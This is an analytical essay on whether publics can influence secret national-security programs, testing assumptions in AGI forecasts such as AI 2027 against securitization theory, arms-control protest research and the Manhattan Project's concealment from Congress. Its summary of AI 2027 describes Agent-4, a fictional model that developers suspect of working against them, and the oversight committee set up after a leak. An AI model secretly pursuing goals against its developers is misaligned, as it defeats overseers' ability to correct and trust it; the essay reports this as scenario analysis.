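# Public Influence on Secret National-Security Technology Programs, and What It Implies for a Secret AGI Project

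## What do AI scenarios assume about the public, and what would test it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do. Forecasters disagree widely about when anyone will build one, but several well-known forecasts share a political storyline. In these forecasts, a government decides that AGI is a matter of national security and begins to direct the leading developer. Most of the important work happens in secret, and the public dislikes the technology but does not change its course.

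That last step is an assumption about political behaviour, and earlier secret programs can help test it. The United States built the atomic bomb without telling its citizens, tested nuclear weapons in the open air while many of them objected, and ran surveillance programs that most of them learned about only from a leak in 2013. What the public managed to change in such cases, how it did so and how long it took are evidence about how an AGI project might go.

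AGI forecasts depend a good deal on whether the public can influence a project. If it can't, forecasters can simply extrapolate from chips, algorithms and the rivalry between states. If voters, protesters or a frightened legislature can slow or reshape a project, two people who agree on every technical trend may still differ by years on when AGI will arrive, and may disagree about who will control it. These forecasts also reach senior officials. Vice President JD Vance read one of them, *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

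The storyline draws on two older ideas, one from international relations and one from law. The first, securitization, means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that leaders can set ordinary political procedure aside. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, someone with standing, usually a political leader or a senior official, declares that something of value (the state, the nation, the economy) faces an existential threat and that emergency measures must follow. The issue is securitized only if an audience accepts that declaration.

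The audience a government has to persuade depends on the case. It may be the whole electorate in an open debate about going to war, or a few dozen people with security clearances for a classified program. If so few people need persuading, a government can treat AGI as an emergency without convincing anyone else. A securitized AGI project, in this sense, is AGI development that a government runs or closely directs as a matter of national security, with restricted information.

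In "Deep Secrecy" (2010), the legal scholar David Pozen distinguished deep government secrets, whose existence outsiders do not suspect, from shallow ones, where outsiders know that officials are withholding something but not what it is. The position of a missile submarine is a shallow secret, since the public knows that the navy has submarines and hides them. Pozen treated depth as a matter of degree, which depends on how many people know the secret, what sort of people they are, how much they know and how soon they find out. People can argue about a shallow secret, sue over it or ask their representatives to cut its budget, but they can do none of this about a secret they do not suspect.

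### How one detailed scenario treats the public

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors wrote it as a month-by-month story, after about 25 tabletop exercises and with comments from more than 100 people. The leading American company is the fictional OpenBrain, its Chinese rival is DeepCent, and OpenBrain's models are named Agent-1 to Agent-5. The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later.

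In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the public becomes involved in late 2026, when many people fear for their jobs and 10,000 protest against AI in Washington. The protest has no effect. Around the same time, the Department of Defense quietly expands its contracts with OpenBrain. In January 2027 the company decides to keep Agent-2 to itself. Only the immediate team, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen officials and a number of Chinese spies know its full abilities. A month later OpenBrain briefs the government because, according to the AI Futures Project, the executive branch is basically the only actor that can still stop the company. By May the president has seen an early version of Agent-3 in a briefing, while most academics, politicians and journalists still underestimate the pace of AI progress.

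In July OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a cheaper model, Agent-3-mini. The public disapproves of the company by 60% to 25%, with 15% unsure. Competing American firms push for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but they fail because the president already sides with OpenBrain. In August White House officials, who know AI is unpopular, placate voters with job training programs and unemployment insurance and point to a booming stock market. Then they focus entirely on the race with China, which they believe they would otherwise lose catastrophically.

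The October chapter complicates the scenario's picture so far of a passive public. Agent-4, a model better than any human at AI research, has given its developers reason to suspect that it is working against them, and they have written a memo about it. A whistleblower passes the memo to the *New York Times*, even though OpenBrain had sidelined or dismissed staff it thought might talk. Until the leak, the public has never heard of Agent-4, which makes it a deep secret in Pozen's sense.

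The backlash is large, and Chinese and Russian propaganda bots encourage it. Congress subpoenas administration officials, company executives and members of the alignment team (who try to make the AI pursue the goals its developers intend). Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, call stopping AI their top priority, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The technology industry and the intelligence agencies reply that America is in an arms race and has to be first. Congress does not believe them. In the terms of Buzan and his co-authors, the White House accepted a claim of existential threat in August, but a wider audience rejects it in October.

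The government then expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee that includes both officials and company leaders. The AI Futures Project gives several causes for this, and public outcry is one of them. Officials were already nervous about the speed of progress before the memo leaked, and they also worried that OpenBrain was becoming too powerful. The outcry adds to these worries and makes them urgent, but the text doesn't establish that it would have been enough alone.

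At this point the story splits. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In November the Chinese leadership, now badly behind, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause development. American voters know roughly what is going on by then, and most favour going to the bargaining table. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why he would stop while winning, and he sides with them over the public. This is the scenario's clearest instance of the passive-public assumption, that the public may disapprove of an AGI project but will not alter its course.

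In the other ending, which starts from the same leak, the same committee votes 6–4 to slow down. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* attributes the vote to "immense public pressure" and the members' own fear that the AI is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its developers did not intend. By March 2028 AI is voters' top concern, most of them want it to stop, and the vice president campaigns on having prevented a dangerous superintelligence (an AI far beyond the best humans at every intellectual task). The committee gives both major parties equal access to its strongest model for the campaign, partly because its members expect Congress, the courts and the public to react badly to anything else. Public support for a deal is one reason Washington and Beijing sign a treaty in July.

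Even so, the public has little control in this scenario. In February 2028 the president chooses a strategy of beating China outright, while a restless public demands stricter controls. Every candidate promises some mixture of winning the race and staying safe. When people at town halls ask who controls the AIs, the vice president mentions a committee of experts without giving details, and that mostly satisfies them.

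AI 2027's race ending was written first and follows what seemed most plausible. Its slowdown ending was written afterwards, as the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. So AI 2027 leans towards a public that protests and loses. However, changing two votes on a committee of ten would be enough to move from one ending to the other, and AI 2027 names public pressure as one of the things that could change them.

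### A forecast with less of the public, and a plan with more

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. He expects some form of American government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In his scenario, Chinese espionage and frightening demonstrations of AI capabilities alarm officials. The leading companies join the effort more or less voluntarily, the core research team of a few hundred people moves to a secure site, and Congress provides enormous sums for chips and electricity. He compares this to the Manhattan Project and to the early spring of 2020, when governments that had paid little attention to the pandemic in February shut down whole countries in March.

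Voters have almost no part in Aschenbrenner's scenario. He relies on constitutional checks and an established chain of command, which he thinks would control superintelligence more safely than a private company would. The government could hardly hide the existence of a project on this scale, because anyone could see budgets and data centers that large, but it could hide what goes on inside them. The public would therefore know about the project, and the essays give little reason why it would have nothing to say about it.

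*AI 2040*, released by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, gives voters a somewhat larger role than the group's 2027 scenario did. In it, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. During the presidential campaign, people keep asking both candidates what they will do about AI, and the candidates try out increasingly dramatic ideas. According to Axios's summary, the plan would slow research, force the laboratories to be more transparent, and spread power across more companies and countries. Rodriguez and Cox, in their digest of an interview with Kokotajlo, describe about a decade of slower, transparent development instead of a breakneck race.

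The scenario is limited evidence about what the public would do. The AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction, and claims only that it is plausible enough to aim for. A reader who replied to the announcement also found the politics underdeveloped. The reader argued that if AI becomes the issue voters care about most, candidates will compete to make bigger promises, and the simplest promise will win. That promise might be for the government to take over the AI companies, an option the reader did not find in the scenario.

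If that is right, public anger could help create a securitized AGI project. The October chapter of *AI 2027* contains a mild version of this, in which an outcry against a company ends with more government control over its work but no reduction in that work. A public might have plenty of influence over AGI development without restraining it.

*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, warns that many people underestimate how far society may resist the changes AI brings. Forecasts may therefore understate public resistance, but the warning does not show how much resistance to expect or whether it would work.

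### Four claims that history could contradict

"The public will not matter" is too vague to test. Taken apart, the storyline rests on four narrower claims:

1. The public learns too late.
2. Disapproval leaves the course unchanged.
3. Side benefits buy off discontent.
4. Fear of a rival outweighs opposition.

If the public learns about the project too late, the scenarios' other assumptions are unnecessary, because even a very powerful public would miss its chance to act. If it learns in time, the outcome depends on whether its disapproval changes anything. The scenarios give side benefits and fear of a rival as the two main reasons it might not.

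**Learning too late.** The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* concludes from its scenario that the public probably won't know about the best AI capabilities as superintelligence approaches. It argues that people outside the companies are already months behind, and that a few months will be a huge gap once AI automates AI research. A small group of company leaders and officials would then make the pivotal decisions with little oversight.

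Testing this on a past program requires knowing when the public learned of it and when its leaders made the decisions that were hard to reverse. Three years of secrecy does little harm to public influence if the program runs for another forty, but a great deal if the decisive act comes in the third year. The scenario's plot is less bleak on this point than the lesson drawn from it, because the newspaper story appears in October 2027, a month after Agent-4 and before the committee votes. By then, the public mainly lacks a way to get its views heard by the committee's ten members.

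**Disapproval without effect.** The evidence to look for here is a binding constraint, which is a law, treaty, court ruling or executive order that stops or limits part of a program. The time between the public learning of an activity and the first binding constraint on it is the reaction lag. By this standard the Oversight Committee does not count, since it rests on an expanded contract and the company's own leaders sit on it. The race ending contains no binding constraint on OpenBrain's project that comes in time to matter. In the slowdown ending the clearest candidate is the treaty of July 2028, nine months after the leak. (The president does use emergency powers in November 2027 to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies, but he does so to give OpenBrain their computing power.)

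The first of two obstacles to a clean test is that unpopularity comes in several kinds. A net approval of -35% is a feeling about a company, the 20% who call AI the most important problem are expressing a priority, and support for talks with China is a view about policy. These can move in different directions. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's net approval recovers to about -20% by March 2028, while most voters want AI stopped. A historian therefore has to compare the outcome with what opponents actually asked for.

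The other difficulty is showing that public pressure caused a change in policy. A law or treaty that follows large protests is only weak evidence, because the government may have wanted it anyway, just as the officials in the October chapter were frightened before the newspaper story appeared. Good evidence would be private records in which decision-makers discuss the public's reaction, or a policy change whose timing fits the protests better than the diplomats' schedule.

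**Buying off discontent.** In the scenario, economic benefits don't always reduce public opposition to AI. Job training and unemployment insurance in August 2027 do not prevent the backlash in October. After the vote to slow down, Congress passes payments for displaced workers, while the public mood turns further against AI. In the race ending, AIs manage the economy of 2028 so skilfully that people are happy to lose their jobs. Perhaps benefits must be vast to work, though in the scenario the large ones arrive only after people have lost any real chance to object.

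The claim could be tested historically by checking whether officials compensated people or removed the nuisance they complained about, whether opposition then shrank, and whether the program continued. But if people protest because a program is poisoning them and the government stops the poisoning, they have won what they asked for, even if the program continues. It would be unfair to call that a bribe. The claim fits better where people wanted the program itself to end and settled for something else.

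**Fear of a rival.** The scenarios rely on this claim more than any other. Fear of a rival influences the White House in August, is the argument against a slowdown in October, and defeats the treaty in November. Aschenbrenner's project also depends on it. One of the futures in the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also includes a race in which safety loses priority, alongside widespread job losses.

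The test needs a program that faced a serious rival and serious opposition at the same time. The claim holds up if opponents succeeded only after the rivalry cooled, but limits won at the height of the fear would count against it. The claim may also be only half true. A government that refuses to stop alone may agree to stop together with its rival, since each side then gets relief from the other's program. In the slowdown ending, the Chinese leadership wants a mutual halt because it is afraid of losing, and that fear leads to the treaty. The test should therefore treat constraints on one country separately from constraints on both.

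### What a public could change

Whether a program's course changed depends on what "course" includes. The public might change whether the program exists, how fast it goes, what form it takes, what harmful side effects it has on other people, how anyone may use the result, or who oversees it. The table shows what each change would mean for a secret AGI project and lists the closest equivalent in the 2027 scenario.

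| What could change | Meaning for a secret AGI project | Nearest event in the 2027 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The government ends the project or never starts it | None: many legislators want this, and the project goes on in both endings |
| Pace | Work slows or pauses | The committee's vote to slow down |
| Form | Developers build a different kind of system, or build it elsewhere | After that vote, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds models whose reasoning people can read |
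| By-products | Officials reduce the harm to bystanders or pay for it | Job training, unemployment insurance, payments to displaced workers |
| Use | Rules limit who may use the system, and for what | Both major parties get equal access to the strongest model during the 2028 campaign |
| Oversight | People outside the project gain the power to inspect or veto | Subpoenas from Congress and the Oversight Committee |

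Public pressure is a stated reason for the slowdown. The researchers choose the more readable kind of model, and public pressure affects that choice only indirectly, through the vote that gives them time.

Forecasters who ask when AGI will arrive care mainly about a program's existence and pace. A public that changed only the by-products would look passive to them, though the people who had borne the harm would disagree. Changes of form are the hardest to score because they invite substitution, which means continuing a constrained activity in another form or place that the constraint does not cover. For example, a ban on training large models in one country would change little if the same team trained them in another, but anyone counting laws would still record a success.

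A small change can also have large effects. A delay of a few months would barely have mattered in many long weapons programs. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is only two months behind when the committee votes, and OpenBrain has lost its lead by December because it chose to slow down. In a closer race, a modest delay matters more to those who want one, and the government will probably resist it harder.

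## How can public opinion reach a program the public cannot see?

People who dislike a program have to make their views known to someone who can change it. They can do this by several routes, and secrecy affects some more than others. Some routes need only a few informed people who care what everyone else would think, while others need a crowd, a plaintiff or a candidate and work only once the secret is shallow.

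### Routes that work inside a deep secret

Public opinion can influence a program the public knows nothing about if officials anticipate how people would react to learning of it. The political scientist V. O. Key gave this kind of influence a central place in *Public Opinion and American Democracy* (1961). He used the term latent opinion, which here means the reaction officials expect. A minister who drops a plan because it would look terrible in the newspapers is responding to latent opinion, even if journalists never learn of it.

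The less likely a deep secret is to be discovered, the less officials fear the public's reaction. Those who expect a program to stay hidden until they retire have little reason to worry. Even officials who expect a leak within the year, and so have good reason to worry, may find it easier to guard the secret better than to change the program.

Officials also focus most on whoever can hurt them most, which is often not the general public. *Politics over Promise* (Miller, 1984) gives an example from the first Soviet-American talks on limiting strategic arms. President Nixon and Henry Kissinger did not pursue a ban on missiles with multiple warheads, partly because the defense secretary and the military chiefs strongly opposed one. Nixon and Kissinger thought they would have to give up too much to win them over. The reaction they anticipated came from inside the government, and it helped protect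 a weapon.

Legislators have a more formal power, because a program needs money. An administration can put a secret program's budget under a dull heading and brief only a handful of committee leaders, leaving other legislators to vote on a total. Those leaders can cut the budget without telling anyone why, but their constituents can't ask them to do it or punish them for failing to. When a program is deeply secret, then, public opinion affects its budget only to the extent that a few legislators try to imagine what the public would think.

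People who work on the program can refuse a task, argue against it in meetings, resign or talk to a reporter. Refusing and resigning need no outside audience, and they do the most damage where the staff is small and hard to replace. Whether this counts as public influence is debatable. An engineer who quits because she thinks the country would be appalled is acting on latent public opinion, while one who quits because of her own conscience is acting for herself, and historians will rarely be able to tell the difference.

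A leak to a reporter can turn a deep secret into a shallow one by revealing that a program exists without revealing much of what it can do. Genevieve Lester's *When Should State Secrets Stay Secret?* treats Congress and the courts as the external checks on the CIA, and judges them partly by what they know and how independent they are. The CIA's reviewer thought it unfortunate that she left out the press. The omission matters for deep secrets because the courts and most of Congress may not know a program exists until a reporter reveals it.

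### Routes that need a shallow secret

In American courts, a plaintiff must normally show that a program harmed her, which she cannot do if she has never heard of it. Even if she knows about it, the government can object that the evidence is too sensitive to produce. Freedom-of-information requests face similar obstacles. Mokrosinska (2022) points out in *Necessary but Illegitimate* that the American law lets the executive withhold internal records from before a decision. She also describes how the Polish government refused to confirm or deny that the CIA had operated secret sites in Poland between 2002 and 2004. Such an answer can for years keep outsiders from proving much of what they suspect.

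Berkowitz, in *Intelligence, Secrecy, and Democracy*, argues that petitions, demonstrations and lobbying carry weight in a democracy because citizens can vote officials out. To do that sensibly, voters must be able to link an official to a policy. In *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, Sagar adds that an incumbent's rivals need information too, since otherwise a competitive election can't test anyone's performance. A shallow secret partly meets this condition. A challenger can promise to end a program whose existence is known, although the incumbent can reply that the challenger has not seen the classified evidence. Elections are also an imprecise way to influence a single program, because they come on fixed dates and each vote covers dozens of issues.

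Foreign voters may also matter if a program needs foreign bases, money or diplomatic support. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf studied how European protests helped bring about a treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Scholars often describe such talks as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with a foreign government and with people at home at the same time. In *Beyond two-level games* (1993), Knopf objected that this approach lumps together different ways in which domestic and international politics interact. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista used Russian archives and interviews to trace how transnational peace movements affected Soviet policy.

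Allied publics cannot object to a program they do not suspect exists. But a rival government's spies may discover it, and that government can publish what they find when it suits its interests.

### What protest could change in arms control

Knopf has produced some of the most detailed work on whether protest changes American nuclear policy. He had organized for the nuclear freeze movement as a student, so it is worth checking his conclusions against other people's. His dissertation, *Domestic Politics, Citizen Activism, and U.S. Nuclear Arms Control Policy*, compares protests under Presidents Eisenhower, Kennedy and Reagan and identifies four mechanisms of influence. (The catalogue of the Office of Scientific and Technical Information, or OSTI, lists no author for it, but Knopf's later work gives it as his Stanford dissertation of 1991.)

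The first two columns below describe his mechanisms. The other two are inferences about what each mechanism requires and whether it could work under deep secrecy.

| Mechanism | How activism works | What it requires | Under a deep secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electoral pressure | It combines with wider public opinion until officials fear for votes | A public that shares the worry, and officials who answer to voters | Does not work |
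| Elite debate | It removes the consensus behind the president's policy, or changes which coalition wins in Congress | Politicians or experts who are ready to dissent | Works only among people with clearances, without activists |
| Bureaucratic politics | It produces ideas that some officials find useful | A faction in the executive that wants those ideas | May work, since officials can borrow an idea from someone who knows nothing of the program |
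| Foreign public diplomacy | It interacts with a foreign government's appeals to the public | A foreign government with a reason to make such appeals | Works only if that government exposes the program |

Knopf found that citizens' movements had some impact in every case he studied, though the kind of impact and the mechanisms differed. In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, Knopf (2018) describes how that impact varies across the policy process. Protest can significantly affect the agenda. It may force a government to do something about arms control in general, as he thinks the freeze movement did, or push one proposal to the top, as he thinks the protests against nuclear testing did. Protest has little influence over the details once serious negotiations begin, but civil society groups can matter again at ratification, when a president who agrees with them needs votes in the Senate.

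Secrecy may explain part of this pattern. Negotiators usually keep their positions confidential, but governments open talks and ratify treaties in public. If so, the result is discouraging for anyone hoping to influence a secret program, because a program run by one country may never go through either public stage.

Knopf also tested his argument statistically in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998), which examined American willingness to enter strategic arms talks during the Cold War. He used a multivariate analysis, which estimates how one factor relates to an outcome while holding other measured factors constant, and supplemented it with case studies. He found that protest against nuclear weapons was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms control.

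That result counts against the view that the public only reacts to what leaders do, but it has limits. A statistically significant relationship is one that chance alone would be unlikely to produce, and the effect may still be small. The study covers only one country and one rivalry. Also, a government that agrees to talks has not yet accepted any binding constraint.

Protest and negotiations may also rise together even if neither causes the other. Rising nuclear tension has often led to anti-nuclear protest in democracies, as the National Institute for Public Policy (2025) observes, and the same tension might frighten leaders into negotiating. A statistical model can correct for this only if its measure of tension is accurate.

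Politicians may also influence protest. *Nuclear Weapons, Protest, and American Political Parties, 1944-2020* (Heaney 2024) compares *New York Times* coverage of anti-nuclear protest with the two main parties' presidential election platforms, whose passages on nuclear weapons Heaney coded as supportive, opposed or neutral. His results suggest that the Democratic Party responds to protests, while protests respond to the Republican Party. At that stage he had used only one newspaper, and no second person had checked the coding. Platforms also show only what a party says it wants. Still, a study that only counts protests before policy changes will miss any influence politicians have on protest.

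In contrast to Knopf, Miller wrote that domestic politics had mostly held arms control back. For example, President Carter could not get the Senate to ratify the second strategic arms treaty, which had taken seven years to negotiate under three presidents, because opposition at home was so strong. The two views are compatible, since activists can help to start talks and a determined minority of senators can still block the resulting agreements.

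Presidents sometimes have to make concessions to win the votes to ratify a treaty. The formal model in *Ratification Premium* predicts that presidents with a reputation as doves can get treaties ratified, but must concede more than hawks do. The concession is usually a larger defense effort in areas the treaty does not cover. This is close to substitution, so a movement that wins a treaty may also have helped to fund other weapons.

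In his 2018 paper, Knopf speculated about one more kind of influence. Protest can make leaders spend time on a danger they would rather ignore, and talks force their staff to write briefing papers about it. Leaders may then learn what the weapons do and draw more cautious conclusions. This could matter even when a movement loses on its specific demand, but it would be very hard to detect.

### Does opinion lead policy or follow leaders?

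Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, looked beyond arms control to many American policy issues from 1935 to 1979. They checked whether policy changed in the same direction as the public's stated preferences. Gilens (2012), in *Affluence and Influence*, illustrates the method by asking whether spending on space exploration falls when public support for that spending falls.

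Page and Shapiro found considerable agreement between public opinion and policy, especially when the change in opinion was large and lasting and people were paying attention to the issue. They also found evidence that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion. They warned against concluding that American government was responsive across the board.

The warning applies especially to secret programs, because pollsters cannot ask about something they have never heard of. A deep secret could have entered the data only after its existence became known, while a shallow secret could have entered earlier. But a survey about a program whose content is hidden measures reactions to whatever officials and journalists have said about it.

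The more basic objection is that leaders may have created the opinion they later appear to follow. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller argued that people form their political views largely from what politicians, officials, experts and the media tell them. When those elites agree, people who follow the news tend to move towards the shared view, but when elites split along party lines, their audiences do too. Adam Berinsky applied similar reasoning to war in *In Time of War* (2009), arguing that American support depended more on whether party leaders agreed than on events such as casualties.

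Page and Shapiro's later paper with Glenn Dempsey, *What Moves Public Opinion?*, found that the content of television news accounted for much of the change in policy preferences between one survey and the next. News commentators had a very strong positive effect, and experts and popular presidents also moved opinion toward their positions. Interest groups tended to move it away from theirs, which is a problem for campaigners. So even if opinion was the immediate cause of a policy change, as Page and Shapiro argued in 1983, a president on television could have shifted that opinion first.

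Leaders also have an advantage when they control the evidence. *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (Chinen, 2009) discusses the months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the Bush administration defended war partly with classified information. The invasion cut short a vigorous public debate, and the administration's two main claims about the Iraqi threat turned out to be false. In a race with a foreign rival, officials would similarly be the main source of information about how far ahead the rival was.

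The public still matters despite elite influence. Knopf's second mechanism works by breaking an elite consensus, and once leaders disagree in public, voters can choose between competing views. Secrecy makes such disagreement harder because the best-informed dissenters cannot speak freely. The public will then hear mostly from the program's defenders, and polls may show support that would not survive open debate.

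### Can anyone hold a secret program to account?

In "Democratic Secrecy" (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson explained why a democracy cannot always simply publish more. Some policies that citizens might well approve of work only if they are secret. Police, for example, cannot infiltrate a criminal network after announcing where the undercover officers will be. But citizens can't hold officials to account for a policy they know nothing about. In a passage that Chinen quotes, Thompson wrote that citizens cannot judge some policies because "the act of evaluating defeats the policy or undermines the process".

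*People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* summarizes Thompson's solution as requiring "second order publicity about first order secrecy". The content of a policy may stay secret, but the public should be able to discuss the decision to keep it secret. For example, a legislature could openly debate whether the police may use undercover officers, for how long and with whose approval, without naming any officers.

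This works fairly well for shallow secrets, but what it requires of deep ones is less clear. A public rule might let the government run unannounced weapons programs if it tells eight legislators. Voters could accept or reject that rule, but if they accepted it, they would be consenting to a category so broad that they would know almost nothing about any program in it.

Officials may answer that the secrecy is necessary. Mokrosinska separates two versions of this argument, one about the survival of the state and one about the government's ability to act effectively. The second has some support from studies she cites outside the security field, several of which found that closed meetings make compromise more likely and produce better arguments. But she denies that necessity alone makes secrecy democratically legitimate, even where the outcome might later vindicate it. People often disagree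 about whether there is an emergency at all, and secrecy stops them from arguing about it when the argument matters most. The American Philosophical Association's Blog of the APA (2026) similarly argues that governments claiming emergency powers to keep secrets need principles that permit this, not just an emergency.

Michael Colaresi is more optimistic, though he starts from a similar dilemma in *Democracy Declassified*. When officials can conceal information from a rival, citizens cannot monitor it either, so they cannot tell whether a secret is protecting an operation or hiding corruption and incompetence. Colaresi argues that oversight institutions can deter abuse and reassure the public while keeping the secrets. Officials have a reason to behave if they know an independent body will look at the files, even if voters never see them.

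He supports this with a statistical measure of how strong such oversight is in democracies, and argues that stronger oversight improves their foreign policies. Hernes, who used to head the Norwegian parliament's oversight committee, called the book innovative in a review. She also noted that most oversight deals with surveillance of a state's own citizens and rarely with foreign policy. Overseers therefore have the least experience in the area that would matter most for a weapons program or a technological race.

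Overseers can represent the public without being influenced by it. Voters cannot see whether an oversight committee is doing its job, and a committee that raises the alarm in public may be breaking the law. A committee's value depends on whether it can stop something without telling the public why. The prospect of a review five years later can still deter an official who cares about her reputation, but the review would come too late to change a decision that became irreversible after six months.

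### How to tell influence from coincidence

Suppose a government has been testing a nerve agent outdoors for six years. In January a newspaper reveals the program, and later that month an accident at the test range kills two soldiers. Large protests begin in March. In June the president signs an executive order that ends outdoor testing. Did public pressure cause the president to sign the order?

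The order to stop the tests was a binding constraint, with a reaction lag of five months. It came after the marches. If it also came well before the chemical weapons talks that diplomats had already scheduled for November, the diplomatic calendar probably didn't set its date. But the accident also came before the order, so timing alone can't show whether the marches or the accident prompted it. Timing can also miss the influence of latent opinion, the public reaction that officials expect before it happens. If the president had stopped the tests in December because he heard that a reporter was asking questions, there would have been no protest to date the decision from.

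Archives may show what he was thinking. Suppose minutes released decades later record a long discussion in May about a local election that the governing party had just lost near the test range, and only two sentences about the accident. That would be good but not conclusive evidence of public influence, since officials sometimes write down respectable reasons for political decisions, and sometimes blame the voters for a step they privately wanted. Minutes and diaries are usually better evidence than speeches, because their authors have less of an audience to please.

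The president's views before the pressure began also help show how much the marches influenced him. If his own scientists had urged him twice in the previous year to end outdoor tests and he had refused both times, something changed his mind or made it harder to refuse again. The marches explain much less if he had always disliked the tests and was waiting for an excuse to end them.

Publicity is not the only possible explanation for the June order. The accident alone may have prompted it, or the army may have already collected the data it needed. Outside experts may also have persuaded officials. *The emergence of cooperation* claims this for nuclear arms control, where a community of American specialists played a key role in creating the shared idea. A comparison can help to choose between these explanations. Suppose a similar accident had killed three people at a second test range that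 was still a deep secret, and the army had responded only with better masks. The accident alone would then look like a poor explanation for the June order, and publicity would look like a better one. A memo showing that the outdoor tests were due to finish in July anyway would weaken the case for publicity.

Without such a memo, it would be reasonable to conclude that public pressure ended the outdoor tests sooner. But if the army moved the tests into a sealed building the following month, that would be substitution, and the weapons program would have survived the protests.

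## Did the public have any say in the Manhattan Project?

The Manhattan Project was the wartime American program that built the first atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves of the US Army ran it from September 1942. Until the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, most Americans did not know that their government was working on an atomic bomb, and neither did most of the legislators who voted to fund the project.

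On 28 December 1942 President Roosevelt approved what became an investment of more than $2 billion in the Manhattan Project, according to OSTI's history, although the report behind his decision itemized only $500 million. His advisers thought bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945. By February 1945 about 120,000 people worked at the project's sites. Despite its size, the project was hidden from voters, so any influence they had before Hiroshima must have come through officials who wondered what voters would think.

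### How the army kept the secret

Physicists began withholding their research on nuclear fission before the army took over. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a Physics Today review of Alex Wellerstein's history *Restricted Data* (2021), explains that this self-censorship soon gave way to compartmentalization, under which people learned only what they needed for their own job. The physicist Henry Smyth, who ran two divisions of the project, joked that the rules forbade him to talk to himself. Most residents of Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, did not know what the work was for.

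The press mostly cooperated. The Office of Censorship could not fine anyone, so it relied on lists of topics that it asked editors to avoid. On 28 June 1943, its director, Byron Price, asked them not to mention atomic energy, atom smashing or anything equivalent, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The weakness of this method was that editors across the country could learn from the lists which subjects to investigate.

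The secret still leaked many times. *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) ranks an article in the *Cleveland Press* of 13 March 1944 as the worst. Its author, John Raper, was a columnist who had heard about a "forbidden city" while on holiday in New Mexico. He named Los Alamos, put its population at 5,000 to 6,000, identified the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as its head and reported stories of huge explosions. He also passed on a rumor about a beam that could stop the engines of German planes. He never mentioned an atomic bomb, but a competent spy would have found the article well worth following up.

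Groves blocked any further syndication, and the Office of Censorship stopped *Time* magazine from running a related story. Groves also considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties. The head of security at Los Alamos thought the project could not have prevented the leak. The commanding officer there wrote that rumors were common in the area, since thousands of local construction workers had worked on the site and staff shopped in town. The only lesson anyone on the project seems to have drawn from the article was to guard the secret better.

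*The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*, from History News Network, reports Wellerstein's view that it was something of an open secret in Washington that the army had a new weapon involving atomic energy. Soviet intelligence pieced together much more. The project therefore doesn't fit neatly into either of Pozen's categories, deep and shallow secrets. It was a deep secret for most voters but a shallow one in Santa Fe, where everyone knew about the guarded site on the hill. This knowledge gave residents no influence. The former director of a boys' school on the site said that local curiosity died down after a few months, when nobody had found out anything more. The country was at war, and residents had nothing in particular to object to.

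### Congress asks where the money went

Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (25 February 1945) describes how the War Department paid for the bomb. The money came from the Corps of Engineers and from a fund with the uninformative name "Expediting Production". When the department needed more, Patterson or General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, told a House subcommittee in closed session that the sums were large because of a secret project. They spoke off the record and only in general terms.

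Harry Truman, then a senator, chaired a committee that looked for waste in war contracts. In 1943 it began asking about a plant at Pasco, in Washington State, where the Manhattan Project was preparing to make plutonium. On 17 June Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, telephoned Truman and asked him to leave it alone, and Truman agreed. The committee tried again the following year, and the War Department again refused. On 10 March 1944 Truman wrote to Stimson that responsibility for any waste would now rest "squarely on the War Department" (quoted in Makhijani 1995, *“Always” the target?*).

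By then the War Department needed so much money that it had to tell someone in Congress. Stimson, Marshall and the science adviser Vannevar Bush briefed three House leaders in February 1944 and a few senators that June. Only seven or eight members of Congress knew about the $800 million they helped pass in secret, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. One of them nearly exposed the project by talking to a reporter. Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, noticed his colleague's guilty look, took the reporter aside and appealed to his patriotism, and the story never ran.

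Members outside this circle heard from constituents about waste and expensive housing. Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the military appropriations subcommittee, wanted to inspect the project in early 1944, but Patterson talked him out of it. Groves later recalled advising Stimson on how to keep a congressman away from Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee (*General Leslie Groves's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, recorded 1965).

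A year later Engel was angrier. Patterson had just asked another House subcommittee for more money, told it that the project had already cost $1.2 billion and refused to answer several questions. On 24 February 1945 Patterson and Groves met Engel and two friendlier Republicans. Engel threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson told them that the project was vital and that he did not know its nature himself. The two friendlier members suggested showing Engel a rough breakdown of the cost of land, housing and roads. Patterson recommended this because he thought it would satisfy Engel "for the time being". He also suggested a tour for four exceptionally discreet members, and a small party from the House visited Oak Ridge that May.

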